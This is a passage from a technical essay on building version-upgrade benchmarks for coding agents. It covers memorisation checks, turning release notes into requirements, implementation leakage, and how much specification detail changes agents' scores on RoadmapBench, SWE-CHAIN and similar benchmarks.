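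A wide range of dates would be useful if the builders compared scores on older and newer releases. Xu and colleagues break their results down by subject, size of change, number of steps, scaffold and type of failure, but not by date. *SWE-CHAIN* is even better suited to this comparison. One of its two xarray chains covers releases from November 2022 to July 2023, and the other covers June 2025 to February 2026. Their upgrades are similar in size, averaging about 1,308 and 1,284 changed lines, although the later code base is larger. The paper ranks its chains by size, not date, and its list of limitations doesn't mention memorisation.

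### Attempts to measure memory

The most detailed measurement from 2026 is by Cuadron and Gupta, who gave each model the first 40% of a hunk from a reference patch and asked for the rest. They counted an answer as nearly verbatim if it was at least 90% similar to the real text.

| Model | Hunks completed nearly verbatim | Chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 61.6% |
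| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 53.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% | 51.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 39.2% |

Differences between models are a poor guide to whether recitation raises scores, because a better model may simply have learned more of everything. The two highest-scoring models are among the three that recite the most, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 complete similar shares of the chains although one recites about nine times as much as the other.

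Comparisons within one model are more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.6 percentage points lower on the projects it could recite than on the rest, while Claude Opus 5 scored 8.9 points higher. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, but the margins of error are wide enough that Claude Opus 5 could still have an advantage of more than 20 points on the projects it could recite. Cuadron and Gupta also found that when Claude Opus 5.5 worked as an agent on the requests behind the 27 hunks it had reproduced exactly, its solutions contained on average only 20% of the same lines. This suggests that a model that can recite the developers' code doesn't usually do so while working.

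This is fairly reassuring about copied text but less so about version upgrades, because a model could have memorized a new interface perfectly and still write different code behind it. *SWE Atlas* has the same limitation: it compared agents' patches with the reference patches and found too little similarity to indicate verbatim recall.

Another approach is to compare tasks from before and after the training cutoff. The results so far don't settle much:

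- *EvoOtter* (2026) tests a system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. It split its cases at the release date of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 162 before and 227 after. The success rate was higher on the later cases, by between 1.4 and 6.5 percentage points depending on the configuration.
- *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) uses data-science questions from the website Stack Overflow. Pass rates were on average 3.5% lower on the 96 questions from after June 2024 than on the 904 earlier ones. It used one date for all 16 models, and the newer models probably trained on later data.
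- *PROBE* (2026) asks whether agents that search for bugs are more likely to find those that maintainers fixed earlier. It found no evidence that they are.

None of these studies uses whole releases, and newer tasks can be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Cuadron and Gupta could not make the comparison because only one of their 4,404 distinct requests was newer than the earliest training cutoff they considered.

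Training cutoffs are hard to establish. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, several developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, don't publish them. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave three different dates, from July 2023 to July 2024, when asked repeatedly. For its private tasks, that study fixed a list of published cutoffs in advance and required all newly written problems to date from more than 30 days after the latest one, 31 January 2026. The study acknowledges that a list of dates can't rule out every form of exposure.

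The same rule would leave few version-upgrade tasks. Some current models have cutoffs in June 2026, so in early December there are only about five months of releases they haven't seen. If all 17 projects in RoadmapBench published every 164 days, the gap in the Optuna example, each would provide roughly one new pair. Each task would then account for about six percentage points of the score. Projects that release more often would provide more pairs, but probably smaller ones.

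Publishing the benchmark may also expose the specification, tests and reference patch together in the next model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduce complete questions and answers from benchmarks in a set of 20. Giving those answers no credit lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. OpenAI recommends protecting published test sets with passwords and marking them with canary strings, unusual strings that developers can search for and filter out of training data. These measures can protect the instructions and adapted tests of a version-upgrade benchmark, but the target release will still be public.

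## Turning release notes into requirements

After freezing the old release, the builder has to describe the new behaviour in writing for an agent that can't see the new version. The maintainers' release notes are the obvious starting point, but maintainers write them for people who will have that version.

According to *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022), users read release notes mainly to see whether the fixes and new features make an upgrade worthwhile, and to find out what might break their own code. The paper quotes OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, which wants notes to "focus on the impact for the user", even a user who doesn't know the technical background. pytest also asks contributors to write entries for users, not for developers interested in internal changes. towncrier, the program that pytest, attrs and pip use to assemble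 their changelogs, is designed on the same principle.

Wu and colleagues also studied problems with release notes, using 909 GitHub issues from 722 repositories. Of these issues, 251 were about content, with 157 about completeness and 94 about correctness. Nearly all the completeness issues were about information that was missing or too brief. Most of the correctness issues (62) were about broken links or wrong version details, so few can have been about a wrongly described change. Breaking changes, which stop users' existing code from working, were the largest group of omissions, with 31 issues. These are counts of complaints, so they probably understate how often maintainers leave out small changes. Users may not notice an unannounced change that doesn't break their code, but a hidden test can still check it.

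In one example, version 2.0 of Keras, a machine-learning library, renamed the parameter `samples_per_epoch` to `steps_per_epoch`. The release note left out that the parameter's meaning had also changed, so an agent following it would have updated the name but still used the parameter with its old meaning.

The contents of release notes also vary with the kind of project. *SmartNote* (2025), which presents a tool for writing release notes, cites a study in which notes for libraries and frameworks were more likely to include breaking changes, while notes for software tools emphasised enhancements. The benchmarks contain both kinds of project, so agents given unedited notes get different kinds of information from one task to the next.

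### One release note, item by item

In SWE-EVO's task for dvc 0.34.0, for example, six of the eight items in the release note link to an issue, and the agent receives the text of each linked issue.

| Item in the note | What the linked issue adds | Can an agent implement it? |
|---|---|---|
| Print metrics files "nicely" | A sample layout with aligned columns, for tab-separated files only | Yes, but the exact output for the other formats is open |
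| `dvc remote add` no longer silently overwrites an existing section | The second command should fail, with a given error message | Yes |
| Use "a workaround" for a macOS protection when accessing a system library | A log in which dvc creates the wrong kind of file link on a Mac | Vague: neither text identifies the workaround |
| Don't try to create an Azure storage container that already exists | The cause, the file responsible and a suggested fix | Yes |
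| Fetch the project's own images over HTTP instead of from Amazon's S3 | No link | Outside the program, and the note gives no address |
| `dvc status` no longer raises an error if the cache is missing both locally and remotely | No link | Partly: the note doesn't state what the command should report instead |
| Fix the progress bar on `dvc pull` | Output in which the counter reaches "4/3" | Yes, but only with the issue |
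| Detect the type of a metrics file from its extension | One example, `.json` | Mostly: an explicit type that contradicts the extension is not covered |

An agent could implement four of these with some confidence: the overwritten section, the Azure container, the progress counter and the file types. The notes on the metrics layout, the macOS workaround and the `dvc status` error each omit something that a test might check. A Linux container also can't test the macOS change directly.

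The issues help considerably. From the note alone, an agent couldn't tell what was wrong with the progress bar, or whether `dvc remote add` should refuse to overwrite a section or only warn. But the issues are older than the code the agent starts from. The macOS report came from a user of dvc 0.23.2 and the Azure report from a user of 0.29.0, while the task starts at 0.33.1. The maintainers may have changed the relevant code in the meantime.

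The dask 2023.7.0 note has nine items, and its links are less useful. Two items concern only documentation. Another changes only a test, so no edit to the library could satisfy it. Of the other six, two have pull requests that describe the problem well. One describes an error type that was displayed incorrectly in Jupyter notebooks, and the other describes how a single broken plugin could disable dask's whole command line.

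The remaining four, including the `astype` simplification, give an agent almost no information. The item "Warn consistently for inplace in Series.rename" links to a pull request whose only explanation is that the previous warning "seemed very inconsistent". Pull requests can be this brief because reviewers can read the accompanying code.

### Passing the notes on with their links

*Exploring Relevant Artifacts of Release Notes* (2022) describes the information in release notes as vague and scattered, and suggests linking it to related material from the project. SWE-EVO does this. To test how much the linked text helps, Le and colleagues ran ten models with the notes alone and with the notes plus the linked text. They ran each model in two scaffolds, OpenHands and SWE-agent.

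| Model and scaffold | Resolved with notes alone | Resolved with linked text | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 16.67% | 20.83% | +2 |
| Kimi K2, SWE-agent | 12.50% | 18.75% | +3 |
| GLM-4.5, OpenHands | 6.25% | 16.67% | +5 |
| o3, SWE-agent | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 8.33% | 6.25% | −1 |

Each row in the table is weak evidence on its own. With only 48 tasks, each task is worth 2.08 percentage points, so most of these differences are small. The scores also seem to come from single runs, and an agent can easily solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

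The full set of results is more persuasive. Of the 20 combinations of model and scaffold, 13 did better with the linked text, six did the same and one did worse. The average resolved rate rose from 8.3% to 11.0%, or about 1.3 tasks. The linked text probably helps, but most tasks remain unsolved.

We can't tell from the comparison why it helps. The agent may learn from an issue what the maintainers wanted, as with the progress counter. It may also learn how to make the change, as with the Azure issue, which names the file and proposes the fix.

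The linked text also adds a lot of clutter. The longest SWE-EVO specification has 22,344 words, and the dvc one includes a log of database commands. *SWE-CHAIN* criticises this approach for leaving agents to sort through terminal output, code for reproducing bugs and references to images.

### Rewriting the notes as a roadmap

Xu and colleagues start with better notes. For a RoadmapBench release to qualify, its documentation must describe the changes in ordinary language, explain the reasons for the larger ones and state how they affect users. Code examples and migration guides are preferred but not required. The documentation can come from outside the repository, such as a Medium article about Optuna or an announcement on the Ruff developers' website. SWE-EVO's dvc and dask notes would probably fail this test because they give almost no reasons for the changes.

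The builders then compare this documentation with the diff, look for changes visible from outside the program, and turn them into a roadmap with several parts. The Optuna roadmap opens with a short description of the library and the goals of the release. Each of its five parts explains the background and lists numbered requirements, and most also describe what a user should be able to do afterwards.

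Much of the roadmap's detail is the kind that announcements rarely contain. One part adds a component that helps decide when a search should stop. The roadmap lists all four of its constructor parameters with their default values, and specifies what the component returns when there are too few results to judge. Another part makes Optuna consider constraints when it picks the best trial (one tested combination of settings). The roadmap specifies that a trial with no recorded constraint values counts as breaking the constraints. A programmer could reasonably have chosen the opposite, and the choice affects which trial the program returns.

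A roadmap also omits some of the changes in a release. RoadmapBench tasks have three to 12 parts, with a median of five, while SWE-CHAIN averages nearly 11 requirements per upgrade, even though its upgrades are generally smaller. The two benchmarks may divide the work differently, but RoadmapBench probably leaves out many of the minor fixes in a typical release. This makes its tasks clearer but less like complete upgrades.

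### Matching every change to an item

*SWE-CHAIN* tries to cover the whole release with a procedure called DecompSynth. Small programs written for each package split the notes into items and collect the linked issues and pull requests, and a person tidies up the result. A coding agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, then does most of the remaining work, although the benchmark also ranks GPT-5.4. The steps are as follows:

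1. Sort the changed files by size and pack them into batches of at most 20 files, 150 hunks and 3,000 lines of diff.
2. Give the agent all the items in the notes and one batch. It must label every hunk with the number of each item that the hunk supports, with "doc" if the change has no effect when the program runs, or with "others" if it matches no item.
3. Check the labels against the batch. If the agent has missed a hunk or invented one, report the error and let it try again, up to three attempts in all.
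4. After all the batches, collect the hunks that belong to each item.
5. Give the agent one item at a time with its hunks, and have it write a requirement in a fixed format. It also sees the related test changes, but only for reference. If the format is wrong, it can try again, with the same limit of three attempts.
6. Give the agent the finished requirements and all the hunks labelled "others". It writes further requirements for any meaningful changes in behaviour that the existing ones don't cover, ignoring such things as formatting and version numbers.

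Let Φ(h) be the set of labels on hunk h. The hunks for item k are M(k) = {h : k ∈ Φ(h)}, and the agent writes requirement k from item k and M(k) alone. This keeps each writing job small, but the agent may describe the same change twice if a hunk belongs to two items, or miss how two items affect each other.

*ReleaseEval* (2025) offers some support for dividing the work like this. It had language models write release notes from three kinds of input. The models did best with commits arranged in a tree, while long raw diffs made their notes less clear and concise. But those models are now old, and *SWE-CHAIN* doesn't compare its procedure with a single pass over the whole diff.

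Step 6 produced 95 of the benchmark's 1,660 requirements (about 6%), covering changes for which the agent found no matching item in the release notes. An agent working from the notes alone would have had little reason to make these changes. The later of the two xarray chains has 19 of the 95, in 11 upgrades.

The upgrade from pytest 8.2.0 to 8.2.1 shows a benefit and a risk of the procedure. One of the six items in the release note concerns pytest's cache folders, which version 8.2.0 had made private. Users expected the permissions `rwxr-xr-x`, which let everyone read a folder but only its owner change it. An agent that followed the note literally might always set exactly those permissions, but the maintainers' code follows the user's default, which may be stricter. The agent that wrote the requirement had seen this code, and it asked for permissions that match the system's normal policy.

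Another item announces support for Python 3.13. The requirement written from it also includes a rule that `Pytester.makefile()`, which creates files for tests, must reject a file extension of `None`. Neither the note nor its linked text mentions this rule, which has no obvious connection with Python 3.13. Including the rule is fair to the agent if a hidden test checks it. But the rule came from the code, and a user reading the requirement would wrongly think it was part of the Python 3.13 work.

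The last item concerns a signed record that lets users check where a pytest download came from. The labelling agent correctly matched it to no hunks, but the specification still requires that users be able to verify official downloads. A coding agent in a sealed container can't satisfy that requirement. DecompSynth could avoid such requirements by dropping items without hunks, or at least marking them as needing no work.

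### Consistent matching and correct matching

The labelling step is the part of DecompSynth most likely to vary from one run to the next. To measure this, *SWE-CHAIN* repeated it ten times on the upgrade from pytest 8.2.2 to 8.3.0, whose 986 hunks need at least seven batches. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and three measures compare the labels within each pair:

- Exact match is the share of hunks with identical sets of labels. The average was 93.66%.
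- Jaccard similarity gives partial credit. For each hunk, it divides the number of labels that both runs used by the number that either used. The average was 94.54%.
- Core agreement is the share of hunks with at least one label in common. The average was 95.38%.

On average, two runs labelled about 63 hunks differently, and for about 46 of those they had no label in common. Most disagreements were therefore about where a hunk belonged rather than whether to add an extra label. The averages include any hunks that were easy to label as documentation. If there were many of these, the runs may have agreed less often about the hunks that mattered.

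High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because the ten runs used the same model and instructions and could easily share a mistake. If the model wrongly assigned the `makefile` rule to Python 3.13 in every run, agreement on that rule would still be perfect. The check in step 3 doesn't catch such errors, since it confirms only that every hunk has a label. In the published pseudocode, a batch that fails this check three times adds no labels, so its changes would be missing from the specification.

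Measuring correctness would require someone who knows pytest to label a sample of hunks independently. Zhou and colleagues did something similar for FeatureBench, using import statements that experts had labelled. *SWE-CHAIN* acknowledges that nobody assessed the quality of its specifications, because assessing even a sample would have been too expensive. A cheaper partial check seems possible, since many items link to a pull request with its own diff. A program could test whether the agent assigned the changes in that diff to the same item.

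### Using the documentation instead

Maintainers often describe a new feature briefly in the release notes and more fully in the documentation. *Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the notes only to find new features, and gives the agent the documentation changes as its specification.

NoCode-bench started from the 12 projects in SWE-bench and kept the ten whose release notes label new features and link to pull requests. These projects yielded 3,263 pull requests, of which 1,571 were merged before 15 August 2024 and changed the code, the tests and the documentation. Of those 1,571, 634 had at least one fail-to-pass test.

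Documentation often omits names that the tests use. In 276 of the 634 tasks, running the new tests on the old code produced errors such as a failed import or a missing attribute, usually because the tests refer to something that doesn't exist yet. Jiang and colleagues therefore offer optional "identifier hints". A program finds names that are new in both the changed code files and the changed test files, then removes any that the documentation already mentions. The hints give the agent the remaining names but don't explain what the named code should do.

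Five experienced programmers reviewed 238 of the tasks, two per task, and rejected 124. They found 77 of the rejected tasks unclear, most often because the documentation change was only a short release note in the changelog (43% of the unclear tasks). According to one such note, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a clustering method called Birch "now supports `n_clusters` being set to `None`", but an agent also needs to know that this setting should skip the final grouping step.

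In another 20% of the unclear tasks, the change was internal and gave users nothing new. In 16%, the code change went well beyond what the documentation described. For example, one pull request for pylint, a code checker, added a warning about `while` loops and also rewrote such loops throughout pylint's own code.

The 52% rejection rate depends partly on the rules of the review. The two reviewers' agreement was only moderate, and when they disagreed, the stricter judgment counted. The sample also took at most 35 tasks from each project, so smaller projects had more weight than in the full set. Still, it seems clear that merging documentation together with a feature doesn't guarantee a usable specification.

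The documentation left gaps even in the tasks that passed review. Jiang and colleagues examined 160 failed attempts by eight models. In about 8% of them, the documentation didn't specify how to handle invalid input, and the agent made a different choice from the developers.

For a whole release, a builder could use all the documentation changes between the two versions. These would describe new features better than the release notes do, but probably not bug fixes, because a fix often makes the program match documentation that was already correct. Four of the six items in the pytest 8.2.1 release note are bug fixes.

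### Too little information or too much

Builders who write requirements only from the release notes leave out behaviour that the hidden tests may check. An agent can then write a sensible program and still fail, for example by keeping the old meaning of the Keras parameter or handling invalid input differently.

Reading the diff fills these gaps, but a diff doesn't show which of its details the maintainers cared about. Some are decisions about behaviour, such as how Optuna treats a trial with no constraint values, while others are matters of convenience or even mistakes. If requirements are written from the code, the agent can be required to reproduce any of these details. Writing requirements from the failing tests, as SWE-CI does, has a similar problem, because the tests also reflect the choices of the people who wrote the solution.

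It is still hard to write requirements without the diff, because reading it at least shows the builder which behaviour to describe. The builder can then try to describe only what a user would notice. Xu and colleagues aim to do this, but their Optuna roadmap also requires a private function, `_get_feasible_trials`, and names the file that must contain it. Optuna users don't need to know either detail. The agent needs the function's name if a hidden test imports it, but otherwise these details only show how the maintainers organised their code.

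## Saying what to build without saying how

The private function in the Optuna roadmap is an example of implementation leakage, which is text that reveals how the maintainers made a change as well as what the program should do. To avoid this, builders try to write an interface-level specification, which fixes the names, parameters, default values, return values and errors of the new code but leaves its inner workings to the agent.

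The shortest requirement in the Optuna task covers only the interface. `GridSampler`, the class that tries every combination of settings, must have a new method called `is_exhausted`. The method takes a study (Optuna's record of one search) and returns true if no combinations remain, which is all a caller needs to know. If the roadmap also included a way to track the combinations already tried, the agent would have less to work out itself.

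A specification that leaks the maintainers' solution makes the task easier, and it can push the agent towards their design when another would work just as well. But if the specification omits a name that a hidden test uses, the agent has to guess it, and a good program can fail if the guess is wrong.

### Five kinds of leakage

Before a task enters RoadmapBench, expert reviewers working with Claude Opus 4.7 read its specification as if they knew nothing about the project. Their checklist, which Xu and colleagues describe, includes a search for five kinds of leakage. Cases from Optuna and dvc can illustrate them:

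| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| Algorithm steps | Find the best trial first, then look at the others only if it breaks a constraint |
| Internal names | The private function `_get_feasible_trials` |
| Pseudo-code | A loop over all trials, with each condition spelled out in words |
| Cause of a bug | dvc tries to create an Azure container without checking whether it exists |
| Refactoring checklist | A list of files to create and of classes to move into them |

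Some of these details give away much more than others. Finding the cause is often most of the work in fixing a bug, so a specification that states the cause may leave the agent only a few lines to write. Knowing the name of a private function usually saves the agent very little work.

### Hard cases

One way to draw the line is to ask whether somebody using the finished program could notice if a detail were different.

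Default values pass this test easily. Optuna's new `MedianErrorEvaluator`, which helps decide when a search should stop, has a `threshold_ratio` parameter that defaults to 0.01. A different default would change when searches stop for every user who doesn't set the parameter. Nobody could work out 0.01 from the old code, so the specification has to include it.

Users can also see the exact wording of an error message, but their programs normally react to the type of error. Benchmarks differ on whether to give agents the wording. *SWE-CHAIN* excludes exact messages from even the most detailed form of its expectations. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents extend one feature over several stages, provides messages along with the names and parameters. Xu and colleagues consider a test unfair if it depends on wording that the specification doesn't give. A sensible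 policy is to give the wording if a test compares it, and otherwise to give only the error type. Including a message does little harm because it reveals almost nothing about the code behind it.

Users can see part of a package's file layout. In Python, the path in an import statement matches the folders on disk, so users can import from `optuna.storages.journal` only if a folder or file exists there. They can't tell how many files a folder there contains or what those files are called.

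A numerical formula is harder to specify this way, because the calculation is the behaviour. One RoadmapBench task asks for a function that computes the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for each row of a matrix and averages the results. The requirement, as Xu and colleagues present it, gives a worked example instead of the formula. The matrix has one row of four zeros and another of three zeros and 1,000, and the function must return 0.5.

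This is enough to determine the right version of the formula. The raw coefficient of the uneven row is 0.75 and the all-zero row counts as 0, so the average would be 0.375 without a correction. Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1), here 4/3, raises 0.75 to 1 and the average to 0.5. The model Kimi K2.5 divided by *n* − 1 without multiplying by *n*, so it got 0.25 for the row and 0.125 overall. It could have caught the mistake by running the example. Worked examples seem a good way to specify a calculation without writing it out for the agent.

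The only reason to specify a private helper is that a hidden test uses it. Python programmers start a name with an underscore to signal that users shouldn't rely on it, and maintainers may rename such helpers without warning. In RoadmapBench's task for the upgrade to Optuna 3.2.0, a test reads new fields of the private class `_CmaEsAttrKeys`, and the requirement lists four of them: `n_restarts_with_large`, `poptype`, `small_n_eval` and `large_n_eval`. The new search strategy alternates between large and small groups of candidate solutions, and the field names reveal much of the bookkeeping this requires.

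### The Optuna 4.0.0 task, part by part

The roadmap covers the 7,794 changed lines between Optuna 3.6.0 and 4.0.0 with 16 numbered requirements in five parts, one for each subtask.

| Part | Examples of what a user could notice | What only a maintainer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Files saved with a trial | `download_artifact` accepts arguments only by name, and raises `FileExistsError` if the file already exists | Nothing |
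| Journal storage | New class names in `optuna.storages.journal`; the old names still work but trigger a warning | Four private files, and the code used to mark an old class as deprecated |
| Constraints | `best_trial` returns the best trial that satisfies every constraint, or raises `ValueError` | The file `_constrained_optimization.py`, the constant `_CONSTRAINTS_KEY` and the function `_get_feasible_trials` |
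| Stopping rules | Parameters, defaults and errors of two new classes | Arguably, how one of them calculates its result |
| Grid search | `is_exhausted` returns true or false | Nothing |

The parts on saved files and grid search describe only the interface. They can still be very precise. For example, if Optuna can't infer the type of an uploaded file, it must record the type as `application/octet-stream`.

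Most of the journal part is legitimate because users import the renamed classes, even though it resembles a refactoring checklist. The private files are harder to justify, because users would see no difference if an agent put all the classes in a single file.

The roadmap describes the two new stopping classes in very different detail. For `EMMREvaluator`, it names the quantity to compute (the "expected minimum model regret") but gives no formula, so a test can't fairly check exact values unless builders expect the agent to know the formula from elsewhere. For `MedianErrorEvaluator`, it gives the whole calculation, which is to take the median of another evaluator's results, multiply it by `threshold_ratio`, and keep using that number from then on. Users could notice each of these steps, including that the number stays the same as more trials arrive, so it would be hard to specify this class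 without describing how it works.

The leakage is clearest in the constraints part. Optuna's pull request *Support constrained optimization in best_trial* introduced the behaviour, and its discussion helps separate decisions about behaviour from decisions about code.

One decision about behaviour was how to treat a trial with no recorded constraint values. The contributor first counted it as satisfying the constraints, then reversed the rule after a reviewer pointed out that two of Optuna's search algorithms rank such trials below the others. It would be unfair to expect an agent to guess this rule when someone who knew the code well first chose the opposite.

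Sharing the helper function was a decision about code, since users can't tell whether Optuna has one copy of it or two. Another reviewer noticed that `_get_feasible_trials` was identical to a function in a second file and asked whether one of them could be removed. The contributor had already planned to remove duplicate code in a later pull request, and the shared private module probably came from that cleanup.

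The roadmap also repeats the contributor's procedure. `best_trial` first finds the trial with the best result, and filters the full list only if that trial is infeasible (breaks a constraint). The contributor chose this order because checking every trial each time might be slow. A program that always filtered first would give the same answer, at least when every trial has recorded values.

Copying the procedure also introduced an error. The roadmap counts every trial without recorded constraint values as infeasible, which includes all trials in an ordinary search without constraints. An agent that followed the text literally would write code that rejects the best trial, finds no feasible replacement and raises `ValueError` in every such search. The code in the pull request avoids this because it looks for a replacement only if the best trial has a recorded value that breaks a constraint.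 The roadmap has a similar safeguard for `best_trials`, which returns several trials, but not for `best_trial`.

A careful agent would probably notice the conflict, because the roadmap also requires existing interfaces to keep working. But describing only the result would have been safer: a search with constraints returns the best trial that satisfies them, and a search without constraints works as before.

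### Do Optuna's own tests need the private names?

Builders might have had to include the private names because Optuna's tests use them. Debian's copy of one test file, *test_study.py*, comes from Optuna 4.1.0, the release after the target. Near the top, it imports `_CONSTRAINTS_KEY` from `optuna.study._constrained_optimization`. If an agent put the constant somewhere else, Python couldn't load the file and none of its tests would run, including the many unrelated to constraints.

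If the file was the same in version 4.0.0, Xu and colleagues had a practical reason to specify the module and the constant. But the imports at the top of the file don't include `_get_feasible_trials`. Another test file may use the function, or the builders may have written a test for it; otherwise, the requirement serves no purpose.

The specification could have left out even the module. `_CONSTRAINTS_KEY` contains only the word "constraints", the label under which Optuna stores a trial's constraint values. The builders adapt the tests anyway, so they could have replaced the import with that word. The specification would then need to give only the word, which is a reasonable part of the interface because existing saved searches use it.

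RoadmapBench's rules also favour this solution. Under them, reviewers should reject both tests that depend on unstated internal names and specifications that state internal names, so a task can satisfy the rules only if its tests don't use internal names. In the Optuna task, the builders seem to have kept the tests fair by accepting some leakage. That is the lesser fault, because a correct solution could fail if the agent didn't know the name of a small filter function, and knowing it hardly makes the upgrade easier.

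### "Grounded" and "conceptual" wording

*SWE-CHAIN* has its specification-writing model describe each expectation and constraint twice. The "grounded" version may name public functions, classes, error types and the conditions that trigger special cases. The "conceptual" version describes visible behaviour in ordinary language, without file paths, private names or details from the diff. Neither may contain code or instructions for making the change.

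The conceptual and grounded versions differ greatly for one of the bugs fixed in pytest 8.2.1. pytest crashed on a certain read-only file system because the system reported "Function not implemented" instead of the usual error. The conceptual version requires pytest to skip creating its cache folder and carry on. The grounded version also identifies the part of pytest responsible, the cache setup for rewritten assertions, and requires it to treat the error code `ENOSYS` like `EROFS`.

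The maintainers' fix was a single hunk that made one file three lines longer. An agent that reads the grounded version learns roughly where the change belongs and what it must do. The text follows *SWE-CHAIN*'s rules, but RoadmapBench's reviewers would probably reject it for disclosing the cause of a bug. But pytest's release note already gives the cause, so a strict task builder would have to remove information the maintainers published.

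Conceptual wording can also be too vague. In the same upgrade, `Pytester.makefile()` must reject a file extension of `None`. The grounded version requires a `TypeError`, while the conceptual one requires only that the call "fail clearly". If a hidden test checks the error type, an agent given the conceptual version has to guess, and could reasonably choose `ValueError`. *SWE-CHAIN*'s rules allow conceptual descriptions to mention error types, but the model left this one out.

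### Five levels of detail

To find out how much the wording matters, *SWE-CHAIN* ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the pytest 8.0 chain with five versions of the specification. The rule for `makefile` shows how they differ:

| Level | Contents | What the agent learns about `makefile` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release notes with the text of linked issues and pull requests | Nothing |
| 2 | Short problem statements | It must reject an extension of `None` |
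| 3 (default) | Level 2 plus conceptual expectations and constraints | The call should fail clearly, and normal calls should still work |
| 4 | Level 2 plus grounded expectations and constraints | The error must be a `TypeError`, and real extensions follow the existing rules |
| 5 | Level 4 plus lists of behaviours and acceptance criteria | The same, restated as separate checks |

The results include the share of upgrade tests each model passed ("resolving") and each model's precision, which falls when the model breaks tests that used to pass.

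| Model and measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, resolving | 44.5% | 62.6% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, precision | 8.9% | 7.8% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.5, resolving | 47.4% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5, precision | 9.9% | 9.5% | 92.1% | 93.3% | 89.7% |

From level 1 to level 5, the share of upgrade tests passed rose by 29.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20.4 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 improved most between levels 1 and 2 and barely benefited from grounded wording, while GPT-5.5 improved most with grounded wording, by 14.7 points.

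GPT-5.5 didn't always do better at higher levels. It did slightly worse at level 2 than at level 1. However, level 1 is not really a less detailed version of level 2, because it contains original discussions, which are often longer, while level 2 was written by a model that had seen the diff. GPT-5.5 also gained nothing from the extra checks at level 5, where its resolving rate fell by 0.3 points and its precision by 3.6. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

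The jump in precision between levels 2 and 3 is by far the largest effect. The clearer constraints may explain it, but so may a single bad edit at the lower levels that stopped most of pytest's tests from running. The experiment also adds expectations and constraints at the same time, so it can't show which of them helped.

The comparison has only ten runs, one for each model at each level. Each run includes 12 upgrades, but they build on one another, so an early mistake can affect all the rest. *SWE-CHAIN* didn't repeat runs because a single chain can cost about $150 with a strong model. pytest is also an unusual package to use, since it is the tool that runs the tests. The results make it likely that specification detail can change scores substantially, but they are a poor basis for deciding which level is best for other packages or models.

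*SWE-CHAIN* uses level 3 by default because levels 4 and 5 come closer to giving the agent the answer. It describes the higher levels as better for testing how well an agent implements a known design. That seems right, but level 4 may be fairer when the hidden tests check details such as the error type for `makefile`.

### Does naming the interface leave the difficulty intact?

The argument for interface-level specifications has four premises:

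1. Hidden tests can call new code only by names and parameters fixed in advance.
2. An agent often can't work these out from the old code and a description of the behaviour.
3. If an agent fails because it chose a different name, the failure says nothing about whether it could do the work.
4. Knowing how to call a function doesn't tell an agent how to make it work.

If all four hold, naming the interface removes guesswork and leaves the programming as hard as before.

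Premise 1 is true of nearly any automatic test suite. Jiang and colleagues found names missing from feature documentation, which supports premise 2, but agents can sometimes guess a name from the project's conventions.

*SWE-CHAIN* allows a second attempt after errors such as failed imports, which roughly shows how premise 3 affects scores. With the second attempt, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate on upgrade tests rose from 58.3% to 60.8%, while GLM-5.1's rose from 27.5% to 38.1%, narrowing the gap between them from 30.8 points to 22.7. Part of the gain may come from fixing other errors, but missing names probably make weaker agents look worse than they are.

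Premise 4 is the disputed one. In its favour, agents still often fail when they are given the names. The best model resolves 39.1% of tasks in RoadmapBench, which specifies the interface in detail. Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 3,603 failed subtasks. It attributed only 6.5% to a wrong interface, and 38.5% to code that compiled but behaved incorrectly.

Some agents also fail to use names they are given. The upgrade to Falcon 3.0.0 required a class `ASGIConductor` that could be imported from `falcon.testing`. Qwen3.6-Plus wrote the class but didn't make it available there, so the tests couldn't import it.

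Wang and colleagues provide more systematic evidence with FEATUREARC, which has a requirements document and a separate "interface contract" for every stage of a feature. The contract lists names, parameters, constants and error messages. A model writes both documents from the reference patch and the hidden tests of new behaviour. The builders then search for names that the tests use but the specifications omit. This process probably makes the contracts more complete than ones written from release notes, but it can turn the maintainers' arbitrary choices into requirements.

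Even with these contracts, ten agents together passed only 62.7% of first stages. They failed the tests of new behaviour in 1,304 stages, and in 228 of these the agent's code prevented the tests from compiling. Interface mismatches caused 61.4% of these compilation failures. But the current stage's specification contained 44.1% of the missing names, and an earlier one contained another 30.5%, so the agents had been given about three-quarters of the missing names and had not used them correctly.

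Wang and colleagues also checked whether gaps in the specifications were causing agents to fail. They sampled 60 stages in which an agent's own tests passed and covered all the stated criteria, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 cases, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. In 12 cases, that expectation followed from the specifications, and in 14 it followed from the starting code. All 60 expectations therefore had support, which suggests that unsupported expectations account for at most about 5% of such cases. However, one author made all these judgments, and the builders had already removed five tasks that required unspecified behaviour.

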